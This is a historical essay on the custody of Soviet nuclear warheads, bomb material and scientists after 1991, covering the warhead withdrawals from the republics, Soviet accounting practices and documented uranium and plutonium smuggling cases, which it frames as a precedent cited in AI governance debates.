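# The Soviet Collapse and the Custody of Nuclear Weapons, Materials and Scientists: The Record and Its Use as a Precedent for AI

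## What the Soviet Union had to guard, and how it did so

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left behind the world's largest nuclear arsenal, enough bomb-grade uranium and plutonium to make tens of thousands more weapons, and a nuclear industry of about a million people. A single state with a powerful secret police had guarded all of this. Its guards, bookkeepers and scientists mostly stayed where they were, but now worked under new governments that often could not pay them on time. The collapse put custody at risk. Custody means knowing where a dangerous item is and who can reach it, and being able to stop anyone from using or removing it without permission.

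The United States responded with a law of December 1991 that began the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, known as Nunn–Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Michael Jasinski, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates that by 2001 Congress had given this and related programmes about $4 billion to dismantle missiles, secure weapons and bomb material, and find civilian work for weapons scientists.

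Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite nuclear custody as a precedent. They worry that a collapsing government could lose control of powerful AI models, the chips that run them and the people who know how to build them, much as many people in 1991 expected Moscow to lose control of its warheads, uranium and physicists. This argument depends on a claim about history that needs checking before anyone relies on it.

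### Why the material is the hard part

Fissile material is material that can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction, so an enrichment plant has to raise the share of the rare isotope uranium-235. Uranium counts as HEU when that share is 20% or more, and weapons-grade uranium is usually around 90%. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors, and a chemical plant must then separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

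Both routes need heavy industry. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, counts four large enrichment plants that the Soviet Union built between 1949 and 1963. The country made its plutonium at three secret sites, one of which, Tomsk-7, also enriched uranium. Few states can afford plants like these and fewer can hide them, which is why the physicist Frank von Hippel (1995), in *Fissile Material Security in the Post-Cold-War World*, called lack of access to the material the biggest obstacle for any state or terrorist group that wants a bomb. Thomas Cochran, in *Safety and Control of Nuclear Materials and Nuclear Weapons*, a 1995 paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wrote that stolen material could cut the time a hostile government needs to get a bomb from years to weeks. His estimate of weeks presumably assumes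 that the government has finished all the other work, but it is hard to dispute that stolen material would save time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), or 8 kg of plutonium. Some American specialists argued in 1994 that both numbers were several times too high. Even the official amounts are small, and Bunn (2006) points out in *Cooperation to Secure Nuclear Stockpiles* that they are easy to hide and could be anywhere once they have left the building where they belong.

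### What there was in 1991

No outsider knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had. In September 1991 a secret US memorandum, the National Intelligence Council's *Impact of Republic Sovereignty on Soviet Strategic Forces*, put the total at about 30,000, with roughly a third on long-range missiles. In January 1992 Robert Norris estimated that there were about 27,000 operational weapons. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) uses the same figure and classes about 15,000 of these as tactical, meaning shorter-range weapons for ground forces, air defence, aircraft and ships.

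These numbers differ partly because some leave out retired warheads that had not yet been dismantled. They may also have been too low. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, disclosed that the arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, which was 12,000 more than generally believed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. De Andreis and Calogero put the former Soviet arsenal at about 32,000 warheads as late as mid-1993, with more than half of them in storage or awaiting disassembly. If that is right, the total in 1991 was probably above the American figure of 30,000.

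The same disclosure was more surprising for uranium, because it gave a figure of more than 1,200 tonnes of HEU, over twice the usual estimate. Podvig later reached a similar figure by adding up the enrichment work that Soviet plants could have done by the end of 1987, about 400 million separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment effort). He subtracted 107 million for power-reactor fuel and exports, 28.5 million for naval and icebreaker reactors and 0.5 million for research reactors. The remaining 264 million would have yielded about 1,250 tonnes of uranium enriched to 90%, plus or minus 120 tonnes. The uncertainty comes mainly from not knowing when the plants received new equipment and how much uranium-235 they left in the waste.

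Estimates of weapons plutonium run from Podvig's 145 tonnes to Cochran's 170, with about another 30 tonnes in civilian stores. According to Diakov's *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (2011), the Soviet Union never declared how much it had made for military purposes, and Russia has not done so since. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) puts the accuracy of independent estimates at no better than plus or minus 30%. Even Podvig's narrower margin of 120 tonnes comes to more than 4,000 significant quantities. These margins describe what outsiders know. Russian officials presumably knew more, but their poor record-keeping makes it unclear how much more.

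Warheads and weapon-usable material were in very different kinds of places. Stern (1996) reports in *U.S. Assistance Programs for Improving MPC&A in the Former Soviet Union* that the military kept warheads at over 600 storage sites in 1989, 200 in 1991 and fewer than 100 by 1995. Cochran estimated that weapon-usable material lay at 80 to 100 sites, mostly in Russia, and some of these were small industrial districts. Chelyabinsk-65 in the Urals had two working production reactors, two separation plants, a plutonium store and workshops that made plutonium parts for warheads.

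The Soviet Union kept a lot of nuclear material outside its weapons plants. Shipyards and naval depots held enriched uranium to fuel submarines and icebreakers. The country also built about 170 research reactors and experimental assemblies, a large fraction of which used HEU. Two assemblies at a civilian institute in Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, reportedly held 8.7 tonnes between them. According to Stern, Soviet planners did not expect foreign spies to take much interest in civilian institutes, and gave them only minimal security even where they stored weapons-grade uranium.

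### A system against spies

In Bunn's account, the Soviet security system was sensible for the country it served. Bunn advised the White House on nuclear security in the mid-1990s and directed a secret study of the problem in Russia for President Clinton. The system depended on closed borders, on giving nuclear workers the best that Soviet society could offer, and on surveillance of everyone by the KGB, the state security service. A worker who stole uranium could not have sold it, because he could not leave the country and the KGB would have watched any meeting with a foreigner inside it. The authorities also did not expect armed gangs to attack a nuclear site in a police state. The system's designers therefore worried about Western spies and gave little thought to thieves.

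The Soviet Union took this approach furthest in its ten closed nuclear cities, towns with restricted entry, each built around a weapons plant or laboratory. They appeared on no maps and went by post-box names such as Arzamas-16, the home of the first Soviet weapons laboratory. A list of them became public only in November 1991, in a Japanese newspaper. De Andreis and Calogero give their combined population as 705,800, while Sokova, in *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*, gives 600,000. Generous subsidies from Moscow let the residents live better than most Soviet citizens, and they had nowhere else to go and no buyers for nuclear materials or knowledge.

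The Soviet system lacked parts of the complete system Stern describes, which specialists call material protection, control and accounting. Protection means barriers, sensors and alarms against intruders. Control means locked vaults, tamper-proof seals, cameras, detectors at the exits and a rule that people enter sensitive areas only in pairs. Accounting means an inventory that staff keep up to date by measuring the material that arrives, leaves, goes to waste and remains. The Soviet Union had fences and guards, but Bunn reports that most buildings with bomb material had no detector that would sound if someone carried plutonium out the door.

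The accounts were worse, because a Soviet plant's books existed to show that it had met its production quota. Officials at the Russian atomic ministry and the nuclear regulator told Stern that plants generally measured only what they produced, and did not record a shortfall within a range of "allowed losses". One official compared this to the rules for vodka lorries. The finance ministry let drivers arrive a certain number of bottles short, nobody asked whether the missing bottles had broken, and the drivers took exactly that number home. Bunn writes that many plants simply defined the gap between input and output as waste. Stern's and Bunn's descriptions differ a little on whether plants knew their inputs, and practice may well have varied from site to site, but either way a patient worker could take a little at a time and leave no trace in the books.

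Plants also kept material off the books. An official of the Russian Security Council told Stern that managers made extra plutonium, perhaps as much as a tenth of production, as insurance against a bad year. Someone could steal from such a cache without causing a discrepancy in the official accounts.

Stern's Russian informants were anonymous, and she and Bunn had both worked on the problem inside the Clinton administration, so their accounts are not fully independent. Still, the Russian officials were criticising their own system, which gives their testimony some weight. Bunn notes that no reports of major nuclear security incidents came out of the Soviet Union, which reassured officials on both sides. But because the press was censored and the accounting could not reveal theft, there would have been no reports whether or not anything had gone missing.

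### What gave way

The Soviet chain of command began to break down before the country dissolved. In August 1991 hard-line officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. By mid-September, according to the National Intelligence Council, every republic had asserted that its own laws took precedence over Soviet law, six had declared themselves free of nuclear weapons, and several, including Russia, had claimed Soviet military installations. The council judged that the physical safeguards and the controls on use looked generally adequate to prevent seizure, but that a nationwide civil war would put them in doubt. It thought much would depend on whether the General Staff, the military's central command, held together.

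No such war came, but by the end of December long-range nuclear weapons stood in four countries. *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (National Security Archive, 2016) takes its count from declassified American intelligence tables, which include more than 500 weapons for medium-range bombers. Records for the START arms-reduction treaty, compiled under different counting rules, gave about 3,000. Ukraine and Kazakhstan each had more warheads on their soil than Britain, France and China combined, though neither had full control of them. The Soviet atomic ministry closed in January 1992. Its successor, the Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom), was Russian, so the other new states became responsible for the plants on their territory.

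Surveillance and border controls weakened at about the same time. Bunn writes that the KGB's successors were weak and the frontiers were open. The decline in surveillance is probably the hardest of the changes to measure, since nobody outside the KGB knew how closely it had watched people. Soviet legislators passed a fairly liberal law on foreign travel in May 1991, and Russia put it into force in January 1993, although the authorities could still bar anyone who knew state secrets from leaving the country for five years or longer.

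The new Russian government no longer treated making nuclear weapons as a priority and cut its funding, so sites could not afford to repair fences and alarms. The best-documented cases of unpaid wages date from shortly after the collapse. In late spring 1993, staff at Arzamas and Chelyabinsk held protest rallies after two months without wages. That July, Mikhailov wrote to President Boris Yeltsin that the two main weapons laboratories had not paid the month's salaries. Two years later, the chairman of a parliamentary subcommittee was still warning Russia's Security Council of nuclear specialists "driven to desperation". The letters were internal, and their writers may have been trying to get more money, but the strikes over back pay were public.

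All this mattered so much because locks and ledgers had never been the main protection. An insider, meaning someone with authorised access who steals or helps a thief, now had a motive and could hope to find a buyer, and the secret police were less likely to notice. Often he faced only a padlock and accounts in which losses were tolerated.

### Warheads, material and expertise

People in 1991 tended to speak of a single danger of leakage, but warheads, material and expertise could leak in quite different ways.

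Warheads could be counted individually, and a Soviet general said in December 1991 that every one carried a serial number. They belonged to a special directorate of the Defence Ministry rather than to the factories. They were hard to smuggle out, and a missing one could not be passed off as a rounding error. General Evgeniy Maslin, who was responsible for the warheads, told Stern that staff physically inspected each one twice a year, but an anonymous Minatom official who also spoke to her claimed that inspectors checked only the electronics and that a dummy could pass unnoticed for months. Most of the early fear, though, was about governments rather than thieves. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a warning by Robert Gates, the director of the CIA, that new republics might sell weapons for hard currency. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary, said on television in December 1991 that if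 the Soviets kept control of 99% of some 25,000 warheads, 250 would still be loose. He seems to have been illustrating what a 1% failure rate would mean, although the National Security Archive calls his remark a prediction.

Nuclear material comes as powders, metal pieces and fuel elements, and custodians track it by weight. A thief can divide it, and its owner may never notice the loss. Every confirmed diversion that Cochran knew of in 1995 had come from research, fuel or naval facilities, and none from warheads.

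Expertise could leave with the person who had it, or by telephone, without setting off an alarm at the gate. Robert Gallucci, a senior State Department official, thought in 1992 that probably no more than 100 to 200 people could direct a whole weapons programme, that some thousands could help with an important part of one, and that tens of thousands had worked on producing the material. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* cites Gates's figure of one or two thousand people with the skills to design weapons. A British minister told Parliament that 2,000 to 3,000 people had access to the most sensitive information (Hansard, 1992). De Andreis and Calogero put the pay of such people at a few tens of dollars a month, when foreign employers might presumably offer several thousand. A scientist who accepted would still have arrived without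 any uranium or plutonium, so his new employer would have had to make or buy it.

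## Eyewitness and archive records of the warhead withdrawal

An influential forecast of what might happen to the warheads appeared in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved. In the Harvard study *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, Carter, Miller and colleagues (1991) worried about how the Soviet military's system for handling its weapons would behave under severe stress, not about how it normally worked. They assumed its designers had planned for a mad officer, a terrorist raid or perhaps a small mutiny, but did not believe anyone had planned for revolution, the secession of republics and widespread civil chaos, all of which looked possible that autumn.

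Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who had interviewed former officers of the Soviet rocket forces, looked back at these fears a year later in *Break-up of the U.S.S.R* (Blair, 1992). He recalled that many Western observers had assumed several nuclear states would emerge, perhaps after a violent fight over custody. Others expected renegades to steal or buy weapons, especially while thousands of small warheads were being moved. Another fear was that a second coup might confuse the chain of command until a disaffected crew launched a missile on its own.

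Soviet officials had a motive to exaggerate the danger, and some people suspected them of doing so. Gorbachev had told Western governments that the arsenal could fall into chaos without economic aid, and The National Interest's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* called such warnings a disingenuous bid for Western money. Spring (1991), in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, complained that Western leaders were using the danger to justify preserving some central authority in Moscow. But by then the Soviet military had had a scare that few people in the West knew about.

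### Getting the tactical weapons home

In January 1990 violence broke out in Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan, where a loose nationalist movement called the Popular Front led the opposition. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, reconstructed what happened to the nuclear weapons there in *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability* (2013). His main source was a participant who spoke to him anonymously in the summer of 1991.

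According to this witness, at least three medium bombers had come to an airfield near Baku to fly nuclear weapons to Russia. The weapons were already on board when a crowd, mostly women, children and old men, got through the perimeter and stood on the runway. Word then came that trucks or buses full of armed men were driving towards the base. The captain in charge had one bomber's cannon fired into the concrete, starting close to the aircraft and moving the fire towards the crowd. The shells cut a trench half a metre deep, the crowd scattered, and the bombers took off one after another.

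A second source, from a different agency, confirmed the outline to Sokov that autumn, but he cites no document for it. The story also does not explain how the bombers took off with such a trench nearby. Published accounts of two more attacks around Baku are less well supported. Sokov found no independent confirmation of a raid on an air-defence unit, and he questions whether the navy kept any nuclear torpedoes on the Caspian Sea, where it faced no serious enemy. Tobey (2012), in *Comments on the Russia Case*, took these and later incidents to mean that Moscow had very nearly lost effective control. Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*, was more cautious, pointing out that in most such cases nobody knows in detail how close a government came to losing weapons, who was after them or what they planned.

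The flight from Baku seems to have frightened the Soviet leadership into acting. Sokov reports that it set off a secret withdrawal of tactical weapons from almost all the outlying republics, which continued through 1990 and probably into early 1991. He believes that by spring 1991 these weapons remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. De Andreis and Calogero, relying on Western estimates, say that ten republics still had them that autumn. The difference of six republics suggests how little outsiders could see. Sokov had Soviet military contacts and is probably nearer the truth, though he admits the date is hard to establish.

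In August 1991 the Soviet president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a portable console for authorising a nuclear launch. On 18 August the coup leaders cut off Gorbachev's communications at his holiday house. They later had his console flown to Moscow, and he did not regain control for about 73 hours. Sokov thinks the other two consoles acquired the president's powers once the system registered him as unreachable, although the details are still secret. The coup leaders used their position to raise the alert level of the nuclear forces. Twenty years later, a former air force navigator wrote online that one morning during the coup the Defence Ministry's warhead custodians had loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft at his base near Khabarovsk, for the first time he could remember.

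Blair judged that the command system, though "compromised and degraded", had kept strict control throughout. It did in the sense that no weapon left its custodians and nobody launched one. But for three days the custodians took orders from men who had no right to give them, and even the head of the air force, who openly opposed the coup, could not stop the alert at his own bases.

A month later, on 27 September, President George Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and naval tactical weapons, and he called on Gorbachev to do the same. On 5 October Gorbachev agreed and added the warheads of anti-aircraft missiles. De Andreis and Calogero reckon that the two announcements covered the entire Soviet tactical arsenal. Each side also took its bombers and about 500 long-range missiles off alert.

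Documents from that autumn show that Moscow was losing confidence in its ability to move its weapons. In early October two senior Soviet scientists, Yevgeni Velikhov and Yuri Ryzhov, wrote to Gorbachev urging him to use the American offer to bring weapons back to Russia. They called events in Ukraine and Kazakhstan unpredictable and warned that someone might use the weapons there for political leverage. Bush had also proposed abolishing land-based missiles with several warheads, which would have removed all the missiles from Kazakhstan. Foreign ministry experts advised against this in November, partly because they doubted that Kazakhstan and Ukraine would let the missiles go. Yeltsin's Russian government had approved its own plan to bring all the weapons to Russia, from Ukraine and Belarus in 1993 and from Kazakhstan in 1996.

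The leaders of the new states met in Almaty on 21 December 1991 and agreed to move all remaining tactical weapons to Russia by 1 July 1992. The shipments went well until 23 February, when Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, secretly ordered a halt. He said Ukraine could not check whether Russia was destroying the weapons. Moscow suspected he was testing how Russia and the United States would react if Ukraine kept them. After strong American pressure, the shipments resumed in mid-April, and the last tactical weapons had left by early May. Blair gives July as the end of the withdrawal, but that may be the deadline.

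Oleksandr Skipalskiy, a Ukrainian general, says in RFE/RL's *‘The Russians Worked Fast’* that many people objected to the warheads' removal and that some officers sent letters of concern. But parts of the military in Ukraine still answered to Moscow, and when a commander told his men that their leadership had approved a shipment, they sent it.

This obedience made the withdrawals fast, but active and retired officers told Sokov in the early 1990s that the bookkeeping was often poor. Units sent warheads to whichever store was close or had room, and some stores ended up holding more than their safe limit. Russia's dispute with Ukraine improved the accounting. Under an agreement of March 1992, Russian and Ukrainian representatives jointly checked each warhead leaving Ukraine, comparing its serial number with the logs in Moscow. Weapons from Belarus and Kazakhstan left without a joint check.

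### Who could use the strategic weapons

Someone who possesses a nuclear weapon, in the sense of guarding it and commanding the people around it, does not necessarily have operational control, which is the ability to launch or detonate it. After December 1991, different parties had possession and operational control of the long-range weapons outside Russia.

To launch a missile, its crew needed permission from the country's leaders and then a further set of codes, held by the General Staff, to unblock it physically. Blair, quoted by De Andreis and Calogero, describes a twelve-digit code and a system that locked the crew out after three wrong tries. Moscow could also bypass the crews and fire land-based missiles itself. The codes and the president's console went to Yeltsin. He was supposed to consult the presidents of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan on a special telephone line, but he was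 able to launch without their consent. They could obstruct a launch only by crude means, such as parking a lorry on the roof of a silo.

Ukraine gained possession of the weapons in stages. In February 1992 pilots of a tanker regiment at the Uzin strategic bomber base refused Moscow's order to fly their planes to Russia and declared their loyalty to Ukraine. The journalist Mary Mycio drove there with other Western reporters, expecting watchtowers and dogs, and found one very young recruit guarding the gate. That fell short of the Soviet standard of security, but it is little evidence of how well the warheads were guarded, because they had their own custodians. On 5 April Kravchuk put all strategic forces in Ukraine under his defence ministry's administrative command, and by the end of the month their officers had sworn allegiance to Ukraine. In May the staff of two nuclear storage units at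 air bases also took the oath, and the other storage units followed by 1993.

From then on, Ukraine physically held some warheads that it could not use. It had no arming codes, and Moscow had removed the target data from the bombers' cruise missiles. Launch orders normally reached the missile fields through the rocket army's headquarters in Vinnitsa. Blair believed that Kravchuk could cut communications there, but that Moscow could get around the break in an emergency.

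In the autumn of 1991 Ukraine's new military staff commissioned a study of whether the country could take full control of the weapons, and it concluded that this was possible in principle. Russian rocket-force experts later estimated that it would take nine months, and Blair himself wrote that someone with enough time can get past virtually any safeguard. But the 1991 study advised against trying. It found that the missiles were useless for deterring Russia, because they could not hit anything nearer than the Urals, and that Ukraine would have to build a whole industry to maintain its weapons. De Andreis and Calogero add that retargeting the missiles required satellite data that Ukraine did not have. They thought that if Ukraine was determined to have a deterrent, it would have done better to build its own short-range weapons, since it had fissile material and much of the expertise. So the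 locks probably did less to protect Moscow's position than the weapons' cost and their unsuitability for deterring Russia.

### The bargaining, 1992 to 1996

Ukraine declared in 1990 that it meant to be free of nuclear weapons, but after independence many Ukrainians began to see them differently. The Wisconsin Project's *The Soviet Nuclear Breakup* explains that some saw the weapons as a last guarantee against Russian imperialism, and that the citizens of the smaller republics had helped pay for the arsenal and could fairly claim a share.

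On 23 May 1992, in Lisbon, the three governments signed a protocol with Russia and the United States that made them parties to START, the treaty on long-range weapons. They also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five recognised nuclear powers renounce the bomb, "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters, their leaders pledged to remove every nuclear weapon within seven years of START taking effect. Blair noticed that the vague wording and the long period gave them ample opportunity to change their minds. Russia's parliament would not let START take effect until all three had joined the NPT, so any one of them could delay the treaty for all of them.

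| Country | Long-range warheads, by START counting rules (1990) | Joined the NPT | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,568 | 5 December 1994 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,360 | 14 February 1994 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 54 (later 81) | 22 July 1993 | November 1996 |

Belarus had only mobile single-warhead missiles and a parliament that largely favoured closer ties with Moscow, so it had the least reason to bargain. It still asked Russia for $50 million for the uranium in the warheads, and it finished the withdrawal almost a year later than promised. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, waited to see what Ukraine would do. In 1992 he tried to keep the missiles on his territory as a Russian base. He got Yeltsin to sign a statement supporting this, but Moscow withdrew it after the United States objected. De Andreis and Calogero think he also needed foreign investors,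 especially American ones for his oil industry, and that their investment was probably worth more to him than missiles he could neither fire nor maintain.

Ukraine held out longest. In November 1993 its parliament ratified START but attached thirteen conditions, one of which repudiated the promise to join the NPT quickly, and offered to eliminate only 36% of the missiles and bombers and 42% of the warheads. Washington had been withholding aid until Ukraine disarmed, but it had already changed its approach in October, when it signed the first agreements for Nunn–Lugar assistance without waiting for ratification.

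On 14 January 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed the main agreement, a joint statement, in Moscow. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in its strategic warheads, mostly with reactor fuel, in a deal worth an estimated $1 billion. In return, Ukraine agreed to send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and it sent 360. Ukraine's parliament dropped its conditions in February and approved the NPT in November, by 301 votes to 8.

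Ukraine joined the NPT on 5 December 1994 at a summit in Budapest, where Britain, Russia and the United States signed the security assurances known as the Budapest Memorandum. De Andreis and Calogero observed at the time that these assurances added nothing to those already given to the treaty's non-nuclear members and to the signatories of an earlier European security accord. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014.

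### Lebed's missing weapons

In the autumn of 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general, said that Russia had lost track of some of its smallest nuclear weapons. In 1996, while serving briefly as secretary of Russia's Security Council, he had received a report that separatists in Chechnya had portable nuclear devices. He set up a commission under an assistant, Vladimir Denisov, to count Russia's stock. Lebed said it found only 48 out of 132. He later changed the total several times, ending with a figure somewhere between 100 and 500.

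Denisov gave a narrower account, saying that the commission had found the portable weapons already in Russia by 1991, but not those that should have arrived during the withdrawals of 1992. In 2001 General Igor Valynkin, head of the Defence Ministry directorate that looked after the warheads, said that Russia had eliminated all its portable weapons. In 2004 Denisov announced that his commission had completed its inventory and matched the records to the weapons.

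Sokov believes them, and thinks the gap arose because units put warheads in the first available store without recording them properly. This fits what officers had told him about the bookkeeping years before Lebed spoke. Portable weapons also have a short shelf life, so Russia would have had to refurbish or dismantle them anyway. But Valynkin was answering for his own directorate, and nobody seems to have checked the records against the weapons until Lebed ordered it, four years after the withdrawal. The weapons were probably not missing, but Lebed was probably right that Russia did not know where they were.

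No foreign inspector has ever counted the Russian warheads, so nobody outside Russia could settle the dispute. START assigned warheads to missiles and bombers by formula and left out tactical weapons. In September 1994 the US deputy defence secretary, John Deutch, put the number of Russian tactical warheads at between 6,000 and 13,000, a range far wider than Lebed's hundred or so. The closest thing to an independent check was the joint inspection of serial numbers in 1992, which covered only the tactical weapons that left Ukraine after the March agreement.

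The other evidence is that no stolen warhead has turned up. This is stronger evidence than the lack of reports in the Soviet years, when censors would have suppressed the news. A thief or buyer after 1991 would have wanted to sell the weapon, threaten someone with it or use it, and police would have had many chances to find him, as they found people selling stolen uranium. Bunn's survey of known thefts through 2011 includes no weapon. Someone may have stolen a warhead and hidden it until it decayed, but this becomes less likely each year.

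### Discipline, incentives and luck

Some accounts credit the Soviet military with keeping the weapons together. Carter, in *Reducing the Nuclear Dangers from the Former Soviet Union*, called the control system's performance impressive because it had come through reorganisations, a coup and the collapse of its own government without a major incident. Blair attributes much of this to the system's structure. Elite volunteers who reported directly to the Defence Ministry kept the stored warheads, and the combat units that would have fired them had a separate chain of command. The timing of the first withdrawals also supports crediting the military, which began bringing tactical weapons home in 1990, well before Washington offered anything in return.

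The claim that command was never broken is harder to defend. Command passed to the plotters in August 1991, and in 1992 it split in Ukraine. For more than a year after the collapse, strategic forces were under a joint command of the new Commonwealth of Independent States. That command reported to several heads of state at once, which in Sokov's view meant that it reported to nobody. Officers formed political assemblies, and in February 1992 a spokesman for them threatened that the military would take matters into its own hands if the heads of state ignored its demands. Russia did not manage to curb this activity until the end of 1992.

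Outside incentives explain what governments decided better than they explain how soldiers behaved. The new states wanted recognition, and Washington made clear that it would judge them largely by whether they joined the NPT. Ukraine resumed shipping warheads in 1992 after American pressure, and gave up its strategic weapons once it had agreed on what it would receive in return. But American money was not yet reaching the men who guarded the stores in the winter of 1991, so it cannot be why they did not sell a warhead.

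Luck also helped, mainly because there was no full-scale civil war or all-out attempt by the republics to seize weapons. Blair thought that no command system could withstand either. If Russia and Ukraine had fought over Crimea in 1992, while nuclear storage units were changing sides, discipline and reactor fuel would have done little to protect the weapons. In Baku, too, the outcome seems to have depended on one captain and on the crowd running away.

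The most important outcome was that no warhead was stolen, and of the two main explanations, the military's professionalism seems to me to account for more of it. The best evidence is the custodians in Ukraine. They had sworn loyalty to a different state from the one that trained them, and their former superiors in Moscow could no longer discipline them, but they kept guarding the weapons until trains took the warheads away.

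## Seizures and court cases of stolen uranium and plutonium

Thieves stole bomb material after the Soviet collapse, and courts in Russia, Germany and the Czech Republic sent some of them to prison. Ewell (1998), in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995*, counted seven unambiguous cases between 1992 and 1994 in which the authorities recovered highly enriched uranium or plutonium that seemed to come from the former Soviet Union. These cases are the best evidence of theft because each ended in a trial and convictions. It is much less clear how many thieves got away, and people who accept all seven cases still disagree about the number.

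### The known cases

The earliest known thief was Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer who had long worked at Luch, a nuclear research institute in Podolsk, outside Moscow. Between May and September 1992 he stole 1.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium, a little at a time. According to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, police arrested him that October because they suspected him of stealing equipment, and found the uranium only afterwards. He had no buyer and was still trying to find out whether a market existed. In March 1993 a court gave him three years' probation.

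The navy lost more uranium, though of lower enrichment. In July 1993 two servicemen took 1.8 kg of 36% enriched uranium from a store at the Andreeva Guba naval base, and security forces arrested them the same day. In November thieves took 4.5 kg of 20% enriched uranium from the Sevmorput naval shipyard. They had it for about seven months, until one suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer and the co-worker went to the authorities. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, quotes the chief investigator, Mikhail Kulik, as saying that potatoes "are probably much better guarded today than radioactive materials".

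By then material had begun to turn up further west. In May 1993 the Lithuanian authorities found about 150 g of HEU in a bank in Vilnius, mixed into a shipment of beryllium, a metal with nuclear uses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* traces it to the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk. A year later police in Tengen, in south-west Germany, found 6 g of plutonium while searching the home of a businessman, Adolf Jaekle, for another reason. Ewell reports that he was sentenced to two and a half years for illegal possession of fissile material. Fox News' *Timeline of Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives five and a half years, which may include other offences.

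In June 1994, German police in Landshut posed as buyers and received less than a gram of uranium enriched to 87.7%. They did the same that August in Munich, where three men were trying to sell plutonium. At the airport, police seized a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides that contained 363 g of plutonium and had arrived from Moscow on a Lufthansa flight.

On 14 December 1994 Czech police, acting on an anonymous tip, found 2.7 kg of uranium in a parked car in Prague. It was enriched to 87.7%, like the Landshut sample. The match suggests that both came from one stock, which Ewell thinks was probably at Obninsk. The police arrested a Russian trader, a Czech physicist and a Belarusian, and in October 1997 a court sentenced four people to between three and nine years.

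The largest seizure of HEU on the IAEA's public list is one of the least documented. In March 1994 Russian agents in St Petersburg arrested people trying to sell almost 3 kg of HEU, which probably came from a fuel plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. In 1998 Ewell classed the case as alleged, because the press had reported it briefly and then published nothing about an investigation or trial. Russia later confirmed the case to the IAEA, along with a separate theft of 1.7 kg that led to an arrest in Moscow in June 1995.

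After 1995 the amounts in known cases fell to grams. In June 2003 Georgian authorities arrested a man trying to carry about 170 g of HEU over the border at Sadakhlo. In February 2006 they arrested a group in Tbilisi with 79.5 g for sale. In March 2010 they seized about 18 g from smugglers who had come from Armenia and reportedly claimed they could supply more.

In June 2011 Moldovan police arrested six people with 4.4 g of weapons-grade uranium. The smugglers claimed to have access to 9 kg and wanted $31 million for it. Moldovan officials said that members of the ring who were still free had 1 kg. Bunn thought the case seemed to involve a real buyer, which made it potentially the most serious in years.

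The table draws on Ewell's account and on the IAEA's list.

| Date and place | Material | Who had it, and route | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1992, Podolsk, Russia | 1.5 kg HEU (90%) | Engineer at Luch; caught at the local railway station | Arrest for suspected theft of equipment | Three years' probation |
| July 1993, Andreeva Guba, Russia | 1.8 kg HEU (36%) | Two naval servicemen; still in Russia | Arrest on the day of the theft | Four and five years in prison |
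| Nov 1993, Sevmorput, Russia | 4.5 kg HEU (20%) | Two main thieves; still in Russia | Co-worker's report, June 1994 | Three and a half years |
| March 1994, St Petersburg, Russia | 2.97 kg HEU | Thief and reported accomplices; probably from Elektrostal | Arrest during an attempted sale | Little published |
| May 1994, Tengen, Germany | 6 g plutonium | Businessman; origin unconfirmed | Search for another reason | Two and a half years for possession |
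| June 1994, Landshut, Germany | 0.8 g HEU (87.7%) | Brokers; probably from Obninsk | Police sting | 13 and 19 months |
| Aug 1994, Munich, Germany | 363 g plutonium | Three brokers; by air from Moscow | Police sting | Three years to four years ten months |
| Dec 1994, Prague, Czech Republic | 2.73 kg HEU (87.7%) | Trader, physicist and others; probably from Obninsk | Anonymous tip | Three to nine years |
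| June 1995, Moscow, Russia | 1.7 kg HEU | Thief; from a nuclear facility | Arrest | Little published |
| June 2003, Sadakhlo, Georgia | About 170 g HEU | One smuggler, at the border | Arrest while crossing | Arrest and seizure |
| Feb 2006, Tbilisi, Georgia | 79.5 g HEU | Group of sellers | Arrest during an attempted sale | Arrests and seizure |
| March 2010, Georgia | About 18 g HEU (just under 90%) | Smugglers, from Armenia | Operation by Georgian agents | Seizure |
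| June 2011, Moldova | 4.4 g HEU (weapons-grade) | Ring of smugglers | Police operation | Six arrests, others at large |

### What the seizures add up to

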